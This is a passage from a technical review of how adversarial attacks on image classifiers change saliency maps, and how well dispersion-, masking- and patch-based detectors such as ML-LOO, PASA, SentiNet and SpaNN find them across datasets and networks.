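| CIFAR-10 | MAD | below 0.75 | 99.6% | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | Coefficient of IQR | below 0.925 | 99.4% | 93.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coefficient of IQR | below 0.5 | 90.1% | 82.9% | 9% |

Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. The last column is calculated from these two, assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If only 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, the 99.6% precision would fall to about 21%.

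On MNIST a high MAD suggested an attack, but on CIFAR-10 a low one did. If Bhusal and colleagues had also flagged high values on CIFAR-10, using a threshold of 0.75, they would have caught 6.5% of the attacks and flagged over 99% of the clean images. So attacks don't always raise dispersion. Yang and colleagues called the increase "universal across different images", but they were describing leave-one-out scores on a CIFAR-10 network, and the claim may still hold there.

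The reversal may reflect the size of the scores more than their pattern. MAD grows in proportion to the scores, and the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 70, so the scores were on different scales. If PGD made all the gradients larger on MNIST and smaller on CIFAR-10, the MAD would rise on one dataset and fall on the other, even if the relative importance of the pixels changed in the same way on both.

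This could happen if the maps explain a probability $f$, because the gradient then contains the factor $f(1-f)$, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. A network is usually almost certain about a clean digit, so an attack might leave it less certain and enlarge the gradients. On CIFAR-10, PGD might leave the network more confident than it was about the original photograph and shrink them. This is a guess, because Bhusal and colleagues don't say whether they explained the probability or the raw class score. It fits their later remark in the *PASA* paper that strong attacks leave CIFAR-10 images far from the decision boundary.

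The coefficient of IQR points the same way. They don't define it, but the usual definition is

$$\frac{Q(0.75) - Q(0.25)}{Q(0.75) + Q(0.25)},$$

where the overall scale cancels out. Adversarial images had low values on both datasets. If the maps contained absolute gradients, a low value means that the scores were relatively even. The MNIST threshold of 0.925 corresponds to an upper quartile about 26 times the lower one, and the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.5 to a ratio of 3. On this reading, attacks made the maps more even on both datasets, which is some support for the idea of a diffuse map, although it says nothing about where the high scores lie.

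Even this rule needs a new threshold for each dataset. If gradients follow a bell curve centred on zero, the coefficient of their absolute values is about 0.57, so the MNIST threshold would probably flag most clean CIFAR-10 photographs as adversarial.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The separation on CIFAR-10 also depended on the saliency method. Clean and adversarial images had clearly different distributions of dispersion with plain gradients, but Bhusal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference with integrated gradients. They also judged the approach unsuitable for images as large as those in ImageNet and for attacks of mixed confidence, though they gave no figures for either. Large images don't rule out every test of this kind, since Amirian and colleagues' local entropy test worked well on ImageNet.

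Yang and colleagues, by contrast, describe their framework as "generic to popular feature attribution methods". Their evidence is their test of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA. Bhusal and colleagues used only PGD in the *SoK* experiment, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But in the later *PASA* experiments, the IQR did little better than chance on CIFAR-10 even against FGSM. The framework is generic in that anyone can compute the IQR of any map, but the IQR won't necessarily separate adversarial images from clean ones.

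A black baseline could explain the difference. With that baseline, integrated gradients gives dark pixels scores near zero whatever their gradients are, so the map partly reproduces the light and dark areas of the picture. An invisible attack hardly changes those areas, so the map could stay patchy while the gradients became much more uniform. That would fit the concentrated features that Jha and colleagues described, also with integrated gradients.

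Saliency methods also differ in how concentrated their maps normally are. The *SoK* survey by Bhusal and colleagues reports average entropies for eight methods, apparently across its tests on images, system logs and malware. With natural logarithms, the entropy was 3.73 for plain gradients and 2.21 for integrated gradients, or roughly 42 effective features against 9. The weaker FGSM attack in Yap and colleagues' experiment increased the effective number of pixels by about 17%. The data are different, but the choice of method seems to affect a map's concentration far more than the attack does.

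People looking at the same maps can disagree too. Bhusal and colleagues interviewed two security experts with experience detecting adversarial images and showed them heatmaps for a photograph of a bird before and after an attack that made the network classify it as a cat. One expert saw concentrated pixels in the clean map and scattered ones in the adversarial map, while the other saw little difference. Both were critical of the maps, and one said that they "need to be validated" before anyone relied on them. Both also asked whether the difference in dispersion appeared for all image types and saliency methods, which it did not.

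Interviews with two people about one photograph are weak evidence of how often observers disagree. But much of the evidence for scattered maps as a sign of adversarial images consists of researchers' descriptions of selected pictures, and the interviews are a reason to include a measurement with each description.

### The same test on six classifiers

The *PASA* experiments allow a comparison across datasets and networks with the same saliency method, statistic and attack. The results below are for U-LOO, which thresholds the IQR of integrated gradients, against PGD with a budget of 8/255.

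| Dataset and classifier | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.49 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.62 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.63 | 15.9% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.59 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.59 | 5.4% |

At this false positive rate, flagging images at random would catch 1% of attacks. The test is perfect on MNIST but close to useless on most of the other datasets. MNIST may be a special case because its digits have a plain black background, where nothing in a clean image resembles the perturbation.

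The signal's strength depends on the network as well as the dataset. When Bhusal and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 64/255, the AUC reached 0.72 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 0.74 for the ImageNet ResNet, but only 0.52 for VGG and 0.59 for MobileNet. They found a similar gap in their own detector's results and suggest that deeper networks learn more intricate patterns and so react more to noise. This explanation is hard to verify with so few networks, which differ in much more than depth.

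Careful tuning can make a detector look more general than it is. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-tested AmI, a detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the neurons associated with features such as the eyes and nose, weakens the others, and flags the image if the predicted identity changes. It relies on the idea that attacks make a network depend on the wrong features, which is similar to the idea behind using diffuse saliency maps, though AmI doesn't measure spread.

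With one setting at its default value, AmI detected 19% of the images from one patch attack, whereas its developers had reported 97%. Ma and Ye matched the published figures for all six attacks only by choosing the setting separately for each one, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. In a handful of examples, the results also changed with the operating system and the software framework.

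AmI's developers tested it only on adversarial images, so they could not measure its false alarms. Ma and Ye's counts suggest that the false-alarm rate could be high. With its setting tuned for the Carlini-Wagner attack, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the classifier, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 attacked images that had not fooled it (92%).

### How training changes the normal map

The way developers train a classifier also affects how diffuse its maps are. In adversarial training, they attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images:

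$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training tends to produce sparser gradient maps, in which fewer pixels have high scores. The reason can be seen in the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain attacks. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift this sum by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so training has to keep the sum of the absolute weights small. Reducing a small weight helps as much as reducing a large one by the same amount, so training pushes weights that contribute little to zero. The input gradient of this model is $w$, so the pixels with zero weight also have zero saliency. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps of real networks to an implicit penalty of this kind.

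In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the effect with the Gini index, which is higher for more concentrated maps. They used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). They also trained a third version of each network with feature-map smoothing, in which an extra block after an early layer blurs the feature maps, mixes them and adds the result to the originals.

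| Dataset | Saliency method | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

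Each figure is an average over 1,000 clean images that all three versions of the network classified correctly, so the differences can't come from attacks or classification errors.

The detection threshold would have to be reset after such a change in training. Suppose a detector for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network flags any gradient map with a Gini index below 0.45. After adversarial training, an attack could lower the index from 0.68 to 0.50, a large drop, and the detector would miss it. A threshold of 0.60 might suit the adversarially trained network, but it would flag the average clean image on the normally trained one.

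The experiment includes no maps of adversarial images and no standard deviations, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training makes detection easier or harder. Detection could be easier because an attack can spread out a map more if the normal map is sparser. It could be harder because a network that resists attacks may also have more stable maps, and attacks that succeed may look different from the usual ones. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 4.8% to 54.3%, so there would also be fewer successful attacks to detect, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 80.5%.

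The small effect on ImageNette may be due to weak adversarial training rather than larger images. The attack budget in training was only 1/255, compared with about 25/255 on the other two datasets, and the trained network still misclassified 88% of attacked images. However, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* reports that the maps of an ImageNet classifier stay sparse as the training budget shrinks, so the low budget may not fully explain the small effect.

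The smoothing was meant to make the maps more stable, not more concentrated. One of the measures Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi used is relative output stability. It takes the largest value, over small changes to the image that leave the predicted class the same, of

$$\frac{\big\| (M(x) - M(x')) / M(x) \big\|}{\max\big(\|Z(x) - Z(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $Z$ again contains the raw class scores and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map can change a lot while the class scores hardly move. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised it from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing brought it back to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered it only from 2.55 to 2.54, which is probably negligible. For integrated gradients, the paper prints both 4.36 and 4.16 for what seems to be the same smoothed CIFAR-10 network.

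Under Gaussian noise, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of normal ones, and smoothing made them even more stable. The noise-based detector *PASA* treats an unusually stable map as a warning sign on CIFAR-10, so with a more robust network it might raise false alarms on clean images until its thresholds were relearned.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, on a five-point scale, whether gradient maps from the three kinds of network gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Participants often described the normal network's maps as "too noisy" or "highlighting irrelevant pixels". The maps came from unattacked test images, but other researchers describe the maps of adversarial images in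 much the same way.

The apparent difference in concentration between two models' saliency maps can also depend partly on the maps' resolution. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares maps from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and from versions of CLIP made more robust to attacks. As the maps become coarser, the Gini index, which measures concentration, stays fairly stable for ordinary CLIP but changes more for the robust versions.

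The earlier 4 by 4 grid shows how this can happen. A map with one active cell in each corner and a map with four active cells filling one quadrant both have a Gini index of 0.75. Merging each 2 by 2 block into one cell makes the corner map even, so its index drops to 0. The quadrant map then has all its saliency in one cell, and its index stays at 0.75. Measuring a map at several resolutions could therefore help separate scattered from compact saliency.

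Results for gradient maps may not apply to other kinds of saliency map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) finds that training techniques which stabilise gradient maps do not stabilise attention-based maps and may make them less stable.

### Whether the maps show what the model used

A saliency map is faithful if its high scores mark the parts of the image that the network's answer depends on. The *SoK* survey by Bhusal and colleagues tested this by correlating each feature's score with how much modifying that feature lowered the predicted probability. On average, plain gradients had the lowest correlation of the eight methods, at 0.105, and integrated gradients had the highest, at 0.777.

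So the least faithful method separated clean from adversarial images, and the most faithful one did not. The averages again seem to include other kinds of data, but *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports the same order for images alone. The researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels with some added noise, and measured the average drop in the network's output. For normally trained networks, the drop was 0.20 with gradients and 0.42 with integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, and 0.13 and 0.33 on ImageNette.

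An unfaithful map can still be useful for detection, and plain gradient maps may be an example. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, whereas these tests remove the pixel altogether. An attack may well produce an image on which the network is unusually sensitive to tiny changes, and a gradient map could show that sensitivity even if it is a poor guide to the evidence behind the network's answer.

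Coarse maps have a similar weakness. Gu and colleagues tested a relative of Grad-CAM on a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They revealed each image's regions in order of saliency and tracked the model's probability for the target answer. On a set of questions the model had originally answered wrongly, the average score along the resulting curve was 0.37 for the Grad-CAM relative and 0.81 for a method that searches directly for the most useful regions. The search method has an advantage because it optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures, but the gap is still large.

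A more basic problem is that some saliency methods produce maps that barely depend on what the network has learned. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers hardly changed the maps, and other work in which the maps were similar whichever class they were supposed to explain. Any change in such a map after an attack mostly reflects the altered pixels. A simple control would be to run the detector on maps from a randomised copy of the classifier. If it still detected the attacks, it would be responding to the perturbation itself, and its success would not be evidence that the trained network had relied on the wrong part of the image.

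## Which attacks leave a diffuse map

Attacks differ in which pixels they change and how far they push an image past the decision boundary, and both should affect the saliency map. If a network were literally a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, as Goodfellow and colleagues picture it, an attack could not change the input-gradient map, because the gradient would be $w$ for every image. In a real classifier, the map changes for two reasons. First, the attack changes the predicted class, so the map shows the gradient of a different score. Second, most classifiers consist of units that output zero until their input is positive, so the network behaves linearly only while the same units stay active. A perturbation that switches units on or off changes the gradient at the pixels that feed into them.

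An attack that alters every pixel can switch units on or off across the whole image. An attack on a single pixel reaches only the few units in the early layers whose window includes that pixel, although the effect can spread in later layers. Attacks on the whole image should therefore disturb the map everywhere, while local attacks should disturb it mostly near the altered pixels.

### Ten attacks under a sliding mask

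The widest comparison of attacks on a single classifier doesn't measure spread at all. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across the image and record the classifier's probabilities at each position. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the mask at position $i$, their score is

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big),$$

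the prediction entropy averaged over $n$ positions. It is zero if the classifier is certain at every position, and at most $\log_2 m$, or 3.32 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The detector flags an image whose score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits. With two classes, that is the entropy of a prediction made with 98.7% confidence.

The score measures the classifier's average uncertainty, although Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the classifier's confidence fluctuates. A classifier that gave two classes 50% each at every mask position would score 1 bit even though its confidence never changed, while one that switched from a certain "cat" to a certain "dog" as the mask moved would score 0.

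The score is also a poor measure of where the evidence lies. Suppose a network has two classes and a logit of 6, and the mask has 20 positions that don't overlap. The average entropy is 0.07 bits if all the evidence is in one position and 0.03 bits if it is spread evenly over all 20, so the more diffuse case has the lower score. With a logit of 0.5, close to the decision boundary, the average is 0.96 bits in both cases, so nearness to the boundary affects the score far more than the arrangement of the evidence does.

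Li and colleagues compared the distributions of this score for 1,800 clean CIFAR-10 test images and 200 adversarial images from each of nine attacks. Their detection tables add a tenth attack, OnePixel, which changes a single pixel. Among the other nine, FFGSM is FGSM from a random starting point, APGD is PGD with automatically adjusted steps, PIFGSM++ is an iterative attack that passes excess changes on to neighbouring pixels, and Pixle rearranges pixels.

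These results are for a ResNet-18 with 96% classification accuracy and a 7-by-7-pixel mask. The last column gives the detector's accuracy when it used a weaker classifier, a VGG-11 with 81.3% accuracy.

| Attack | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy with VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96% | 81.5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90% | 80.5% |
| Pixle | 96% | 18% | 89% | 75% |
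| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% | 77% |
| FFGSM | 86% | 22% | 82% | 75.5% |
| PIFGSM++ | 83% | 25% | 79% | 74% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76% | 77% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75% | 74.5% |
| OnePixel | 77% | 30% | 73.5% | 56% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% | 55.5% |

The share of clean images flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with a test of 100 adversarial and 100 clean images per attack. At that size, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The best result was 96.5%, for JSMA with a 3 by 3 pixel mask. Li and colleagues summarise the results as over 62% in most cases.

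The share of clean images flagged varies so much because the paper uses the best threshold for each attack, which a defender could not choose without knowing the attack. With the common threshold of 0.1 bits, the paper reports accuracies above 75% for all attacks except BIM and OnePixel.

The order of the attacks mostly fits the idea that the score measures nearness to the decision boundary. JSMA and DeepFool, which normally stop once the class changes, were the easiest to detect. BIM, PGD, APGD and PIFGSM++ are iterative and usually continue after that, and their scores were distributed much like those of clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that some attacks remove the original features and add features of the new class, so the wrong prediction doesn't change when the image is masked. That is compatible with a large distance from the boundary. Like Yang and colleagues, they don't check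 whether the prediction for the unmasked image would separate the attacks nearly as well.

They also conclude that better classifiers make better detectors, because a weak classifier is uncertain about clean images too. A ResNet-18 with 80.8% accuracy did much worse than the one in the table, with detection accuracies between 52% and 78%. But the VGG-11 did about as well as the strong ResNet-18 on PGD and APGD, so the relation isn't strict. A deeper network, a ResNet-50 with 79.1% accuracy, didn't solve the hard cases either. With it, the test was right 51.5% of the time for BIM and 51% for OnePixel, barely better than chance.

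The comparison with adversarial training is less informative because the two figures measure different things. Retrained classifiers resisted about 47% of PGD attacks, while the detector's alarms were 76% accurate on a mixture of attacked and clean images.

### Single-step attacks and attacks that stop at the boundary

The evidence that an attack makes the map more diffuse is stronger for FGSM than for most attacks. FGSM raised the average entropy in Yap and colleagues' experiment, and Amirian and colleagues used a local entropy test to detect about 95% of FGSM images at a 1% false positive rate. A plausible explanation is that FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, so it can switch units on and off everywhere, including in plain areas of sky or wall that would otherwise contribute little.

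The same property makes the result hard to interpret, because neither experiment ruled out that harmless noise of the same size would have the same effect.

FGSM takes a single step, which can land at any distance from the decision boundary, so tests that respond to nearness to the boundary give mixed results. The sliding mask caught most FGSM images, but ML-LOO did not when it was trained only on Carlini-Wagner images.

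DeepFool, the Boundary attack and Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$ leave the image almost on the decision boundary, usually with a much smaller change than FGSM makes. Amirian and colleagues still detected DeepFool and Boundary images almost as often as FGSM images. This suggests that added texture does not fully explain diffuse maps, because if it did, these attacks should affect the map much less than FGSM does. A near tie between classes may itself produce a scattered map. The object still supports the correct class, so the wrong class needs only a little extra support, which the attack can collect from many parts of the image. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it by comparing DeepFool images with clean images that are equally close to a tie.

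The sliding mask's high detection rate for DeepFool is no evidence of a diffuse map, since masking tests respond to the near tie itself.

### Iterative and high-confidence attacks

The most direct evidence that PGD leaves a diffuse map comes from the pictures in Kotyan and Vargas. They plotted maps for the correct class and the wrong one, and under PGD the gradient map became more diffuse for both, so the switch of class can't be the whole explanation.

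The Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stayed in place in the same examples, but the two results need not conflict. Grad-CAM's cells are coarse, and it averages the gradient over each feature map, which removes most of the fine speckle that a gradient map shows. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that PGD leaves the network's region of interest in place and changes the activations inside it.

These are only a few pictures, and the statistics from other experiments are mixed. Bhusal and colleagues found that PGD made gradient scores more even on two datasets, whereas Jha and colleagues, using integrated gradients, described the features behind wrong answers as concentrated. None of these studies varied the attack's confidence while measuring spread, so it is unclear whether a high-confidence attack leaves a more diffuse map than one that barely succeeds. A longer attack could make the map more diffuse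 because it disturbs more units, or less diffuse because it also builds up strong features of the wrong class, which may be in one place.

The detection results for PGD also seem to conflict. Li and colleagues' detector was right 76% of the time, while Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.999 for ML-LOO, also for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but one can be roughly converted to the other. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 76% at the best threshold would correspond to an AUC of about 0.84, which is still far below 0.999.

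One possible reason is attack strength, which has opposite effects on the two tests. A strong attack makes the network confident in the wrong class, which lowers the entropy under the mask. It also disturbs the internal activations more, which seems to help ML-LOO. The PGD attack in ML-LOO's main test was probably strong, because a rival detector, KD+BU, scores the same on those images as on a set with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. Li and colleagues don't state their budget, but if it was similar, the two tests would disagree in this way.

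Attack strength therefore matters mainly because the tests use different layers. The sliding mask uses only the output probabilities, while ML-LOO also uses internal neurons. In Al Bared and Nassar's re-test, adding these neurons raised the AUC for PGD only from 0.748 to 0.806, so they may account for just part of the gap.

The remaining difference, probably the largest, is training. ML-LOO was trained on PGD images, whereas the sliding mask has one threshold to adjust. When ML-LOO was trained on Carlini-Wagner images instead, its AUC for PGD images of apparently mixed strength was 0.879, not far above the 0.84 estimated for the sliding mask. The near-perfect result therefore shows that a trained detector can recognise a particular PGD attack, but not that PGD leaves a sign that a simple, fixed test could find.

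BIM shows how much an attack's settings may matter. The sliding mask was right only 62.5% of the time for BIM, although BIM is nearly the same attack as PGD, and *PASA* had a similar gap between the two on MNIST. The names "PGD" and "BIM" don't specify the number or size of the steps.

### Attacks on a few pixels

An attack that changes only a few pixels has to change them a lot. In the examples of Kotyan and Vargas, the gradient map for the wrong class shifted to the altered pixels, while the map for the correct class hardly changed. In the Grad-CAM maps, saliency sometimes moved towards the altered pixels and sometimes away from them. In some cases, saliency for one class moved away from an altered pixel while saliency for another class concentrated on it. Kotyan and Vargas take this as a sign that some learned features are complementary, so that strengthening one weakens the other.

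Here the saliency shifts without spreading much, as expected if a local change mainly affects the map nearby. Kotyan and Vargas partly attribute the contrast with PGD to the attacker's knowledge, since PGD uses the network's gradients and their pixel attack does not. But the two attacks also differ in how many pixels they change, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two differences. Testing JSMA would help, because it uses gradients but changes few pixels.

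Amirian and colleagues' single-pixel result doesn't fit this pattern. Their test flags images whose saliency maps have more texture overall, yet it caught about 92% of the single-pixel adversarial images.

The sliding mask's accuracy on three attacks of this type was 96% for JSMA, 89% for Pixle and 73.5% for OnePixel. JSMA's figure is probably high because the attack tends to stop near the boundary. For OnePixel, averaging over mask positions may hide the signal. If a 7 by 7 mask moves one pixel at a time over a 32 by 32 image, it has 676 positions, and at most 49 of them cover the altered pixel. Covering that pixel removes the attack and could bring back the correct class, but 93% of the average comes from positions that leave the attack untouched. A test for a small cluster of positions where the classifier's answer differs might do better. Li and colleagues map the entropy at each position,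 but their detector uses only the average.

Failed attacks may be another reason. Changing one pixel often isn't enough to fool an accurate classifier, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they treated attempts that left the class unchanged.

### Visible patches

A visible patch makes the map more concentrated, the opposite of the usual prediction. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, measured this on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, using a VGG19 classifier. They placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in the top left corner of each photograph, away from the main object in most cases, and computed the share of the Grad-CAM map that fell on it. The patch covered 8.2% of the picture, so an even map would have had 8.2% of its saliency there. The average share was 76% for ordinary targeted patches and 51% for untargeted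 ones.

Patches draw saliency because the attacker can change only the pixels inside them, so those pixels have to cause the change of class. With no limit on how much each pixel changes, a patch can also contain much stronger features of the target class than any natural object would. A patch meant to work on many photographs also can't rely on the background. The untargeted patches probably drew less saliency because they only had to suppress the correct class, and something else in the photograph could then support the class that won.

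These shares put a ceiling on the entropy of the map. Suppose that a share $e$ of the saliency falls on a share $a$ of the image. The map is as diffuse as possible if the saliency is even inside the patch and even outside it, and its effective size is then

$$\Big(\frac{a}{e}\Big)^{e}\Big(\frac{1-a}{1-e}\Big)^{1-e}$$

as a share of the image. For a targeted patch with $e = 0.76$, this is 25%. For an untargeted one with $e = 0.51$, it is 54%. The clean Grad-CAM maps of Crum and colleagues had average effective sizes between 49% and 65%, although for different networks and photographs. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore tend to rate a targeted patch as safer than an ordinary photograph, and it could hardly tell an untargeted one from a normal image.

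Gradient maps may show the effect less clearly. In *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing*, Cheng and Wang (2022) found that a classifier's saliency centres on the patch when the attack succeeds, but the highlighted pixels can still be scattered. They had to remove isolated pixels and fill small holes to get a usable region from the map. The entropy of such a map could stay fairly high even with a bright patch in it, because faint speckle adds up in the entropy calculation.

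The concentration also appears in an attack on face recognition. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports that the patch draws nearly all of the model's activity away from the rest of the face. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and the maps show the summed activity of the last feature layer, not the saliency for a particular identity.

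### Detectors that look for concentration

Several defences use this concentration in the saliency map to find patches. An early one, *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), targets patches that work on many images. A concentrated map isn't enough to identify an attack, because the map of a clean photograph of a dog may be concentrated on the dog. SentiNet therefore uses Grad-CAM to find a suspicious region and then tests what that region does in other images.

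SentiNet first keeps every part of the map above 15% of the maximum. To separate the patch from the real object, it also makes maps for other classes that seem to be in the picture and subtracts them. It then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many the classifier now puts in the suspicious class. A large region could cause errors just by covering the objects, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content and measures the classifier's confidence. An adversarial region changes many answers, while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier fairly confident. SentiNet learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images and flags anything outside it.

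Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a VGG-16 classifier with the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues, which covered about a quarter of each image. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet detected 333 of these, or 98.5%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. They also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and raised a false alarm in 9.8% of the 610 frames without one. The method depends on the patch also working on other photographs, so it might miss a patch optimised for a single image.

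Cheng and Wang use saliency to repair the image instead of flagging it as adversarial. Their method weakens sharp local changes, such as the noisy texture of a patch, in regions that are also salient to the classifier. On VGG16, a patch covering 1.7% of the picture reduced classification accuracy from 72% to below 1%. An earlier method that ignored saliency restored accuracy to 59%, and adding the saliency map raised it to 63%. On Inception v3, where the attack succeeded less often, saliency made almost no difference. The whole approach has this limitation, because a patch that doesn't influence the classifier won't stand out in its saliency map.

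*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) measures how concentration changes with the threshold used to define it. It adds up the activations of the first convolutional layer across its feature maps, marks the cells above a threshold, and groups neighbouring marked cells into clusters. It repeats the marking and grouping for 20 thresholds from 0 to 95% of the maximum, each time recording the number of marked cells, the number of clusters, and the average and variation of the distances within the clusters. A small network is then used to detect from these 80 numbers whether the image contains a patch.

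SpaNN uses activations without a class score, so it doesn't use a saliency map in the strict sense and can detect a patch that fails to change the network's answer. Its reasons for using many thresholds also apply to saliency maps. The best single threshold depends on the dataset, the network and the attack, and an attacker could aim for a map that looks normal at that threshold.

They trained SpaNN on images with one patch and tested it on images with up to four. These are the detection accuracies for successful attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with patches that each covered about 2% of the picture:

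| Number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| Two | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| Four | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |

Themis looks for a dense region of activity and checks whether covering it changes the answer. It did slightly better than SpaNN with one patch but much worse with several, presumably because covering one patch leaves the others in place. Jedi looks for areas where the pixels themselves have high entropy. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to recognise patches. Attacks with several patches also complicate the contrast between concentrated and diffuse maps, because four patches in different parts of a picture could produce a map that is dense at each patch but scattered over the image. A single entropy value would describe such a map poorly.

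A defence for robots that act on camera images also shows that concentrated saliency alone doesn't identify an adversarial patch. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) first checks whether the image agrees with the robot's own measurements of its position. If not, it uses averaged gradients to find the regions causing the mismatch. Both the patch and the real robot arm score high, so the defence has to exclude the area where it expects the arm to be before it can hide the patch from the model.

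A more general sign is still needed even when a detector can be trained on known patches. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that classifiers with perfect accuracy on the kinds of patch in their training data did drastically worse on new kinds. Concentration in the saliency map might transfer better, because it results from how a patch works rather than how it looks. But Subramanya and colleagues designed patches to avoid showing up in Grad-CAM maps, and reduced the patch's share of the map to 6.8% for targeted attacks and 2.6% for untargeted ones. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, report that patches made inconspicuous to people also defeat several patch defences.

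### The types of attack compared

The last column gives the accuracy of Li and colleagues' sliding-mask test with the stronger ResNet-18 and the 7 by 7 mask. This accuracy does not measure spread.

| Type of attack | Effect on the saliency map | Strength of the evidence | Sliding-mask accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (FGSM, FFGSM) | More diffuse, with fine texture across the image | Moderate: large tests for FGSM, but no comparison with harmless noise | 82–86% |
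| Stops at the boundary (DeepFool, Boundary) | More texture over a wider area | Moderate: one large test | 90% (DeepFool only) |
| Iterative or high-confidence (PGD, BIM, APGD, PIFGSM++) | Gradient maps more diffuse under PGD; Grad-CAM may stay in place | Weak: a few pictures and indirect statistics | 63–79% |
| Few pixels (OnePixel, JSMA, Pixle) | Moves towards or away from the altered pixels | Weak: a few pictures, and one large test that found widespread texture | 74–96% |
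| Visible patch | Concentrates on the patch | Strong for ordinary patches and Grad-CAM | Not tested |

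## Attention weights in vision transformers

Most of the experiments described so far used convolutional networks, which need an extra step to compute a saliency map. When a vision transformer classifies an image, it computes attention weights between parts of the image. Plotting these weights as a heatmap produces something similar to a saliency map with almost no extra work. But most detectors that use these weights do not measure how spread out they are.

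### From patches to attention weights

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect the standard vision transformer, which cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a token called CLS that belongs to no patch. The tokens pass through 12 blocks, and the final classification uses only the CLS token, so evidence in the image must reach that token to affect the result.

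Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Within a block, the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives it a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The attention weights and the output for token $i$ are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad b_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

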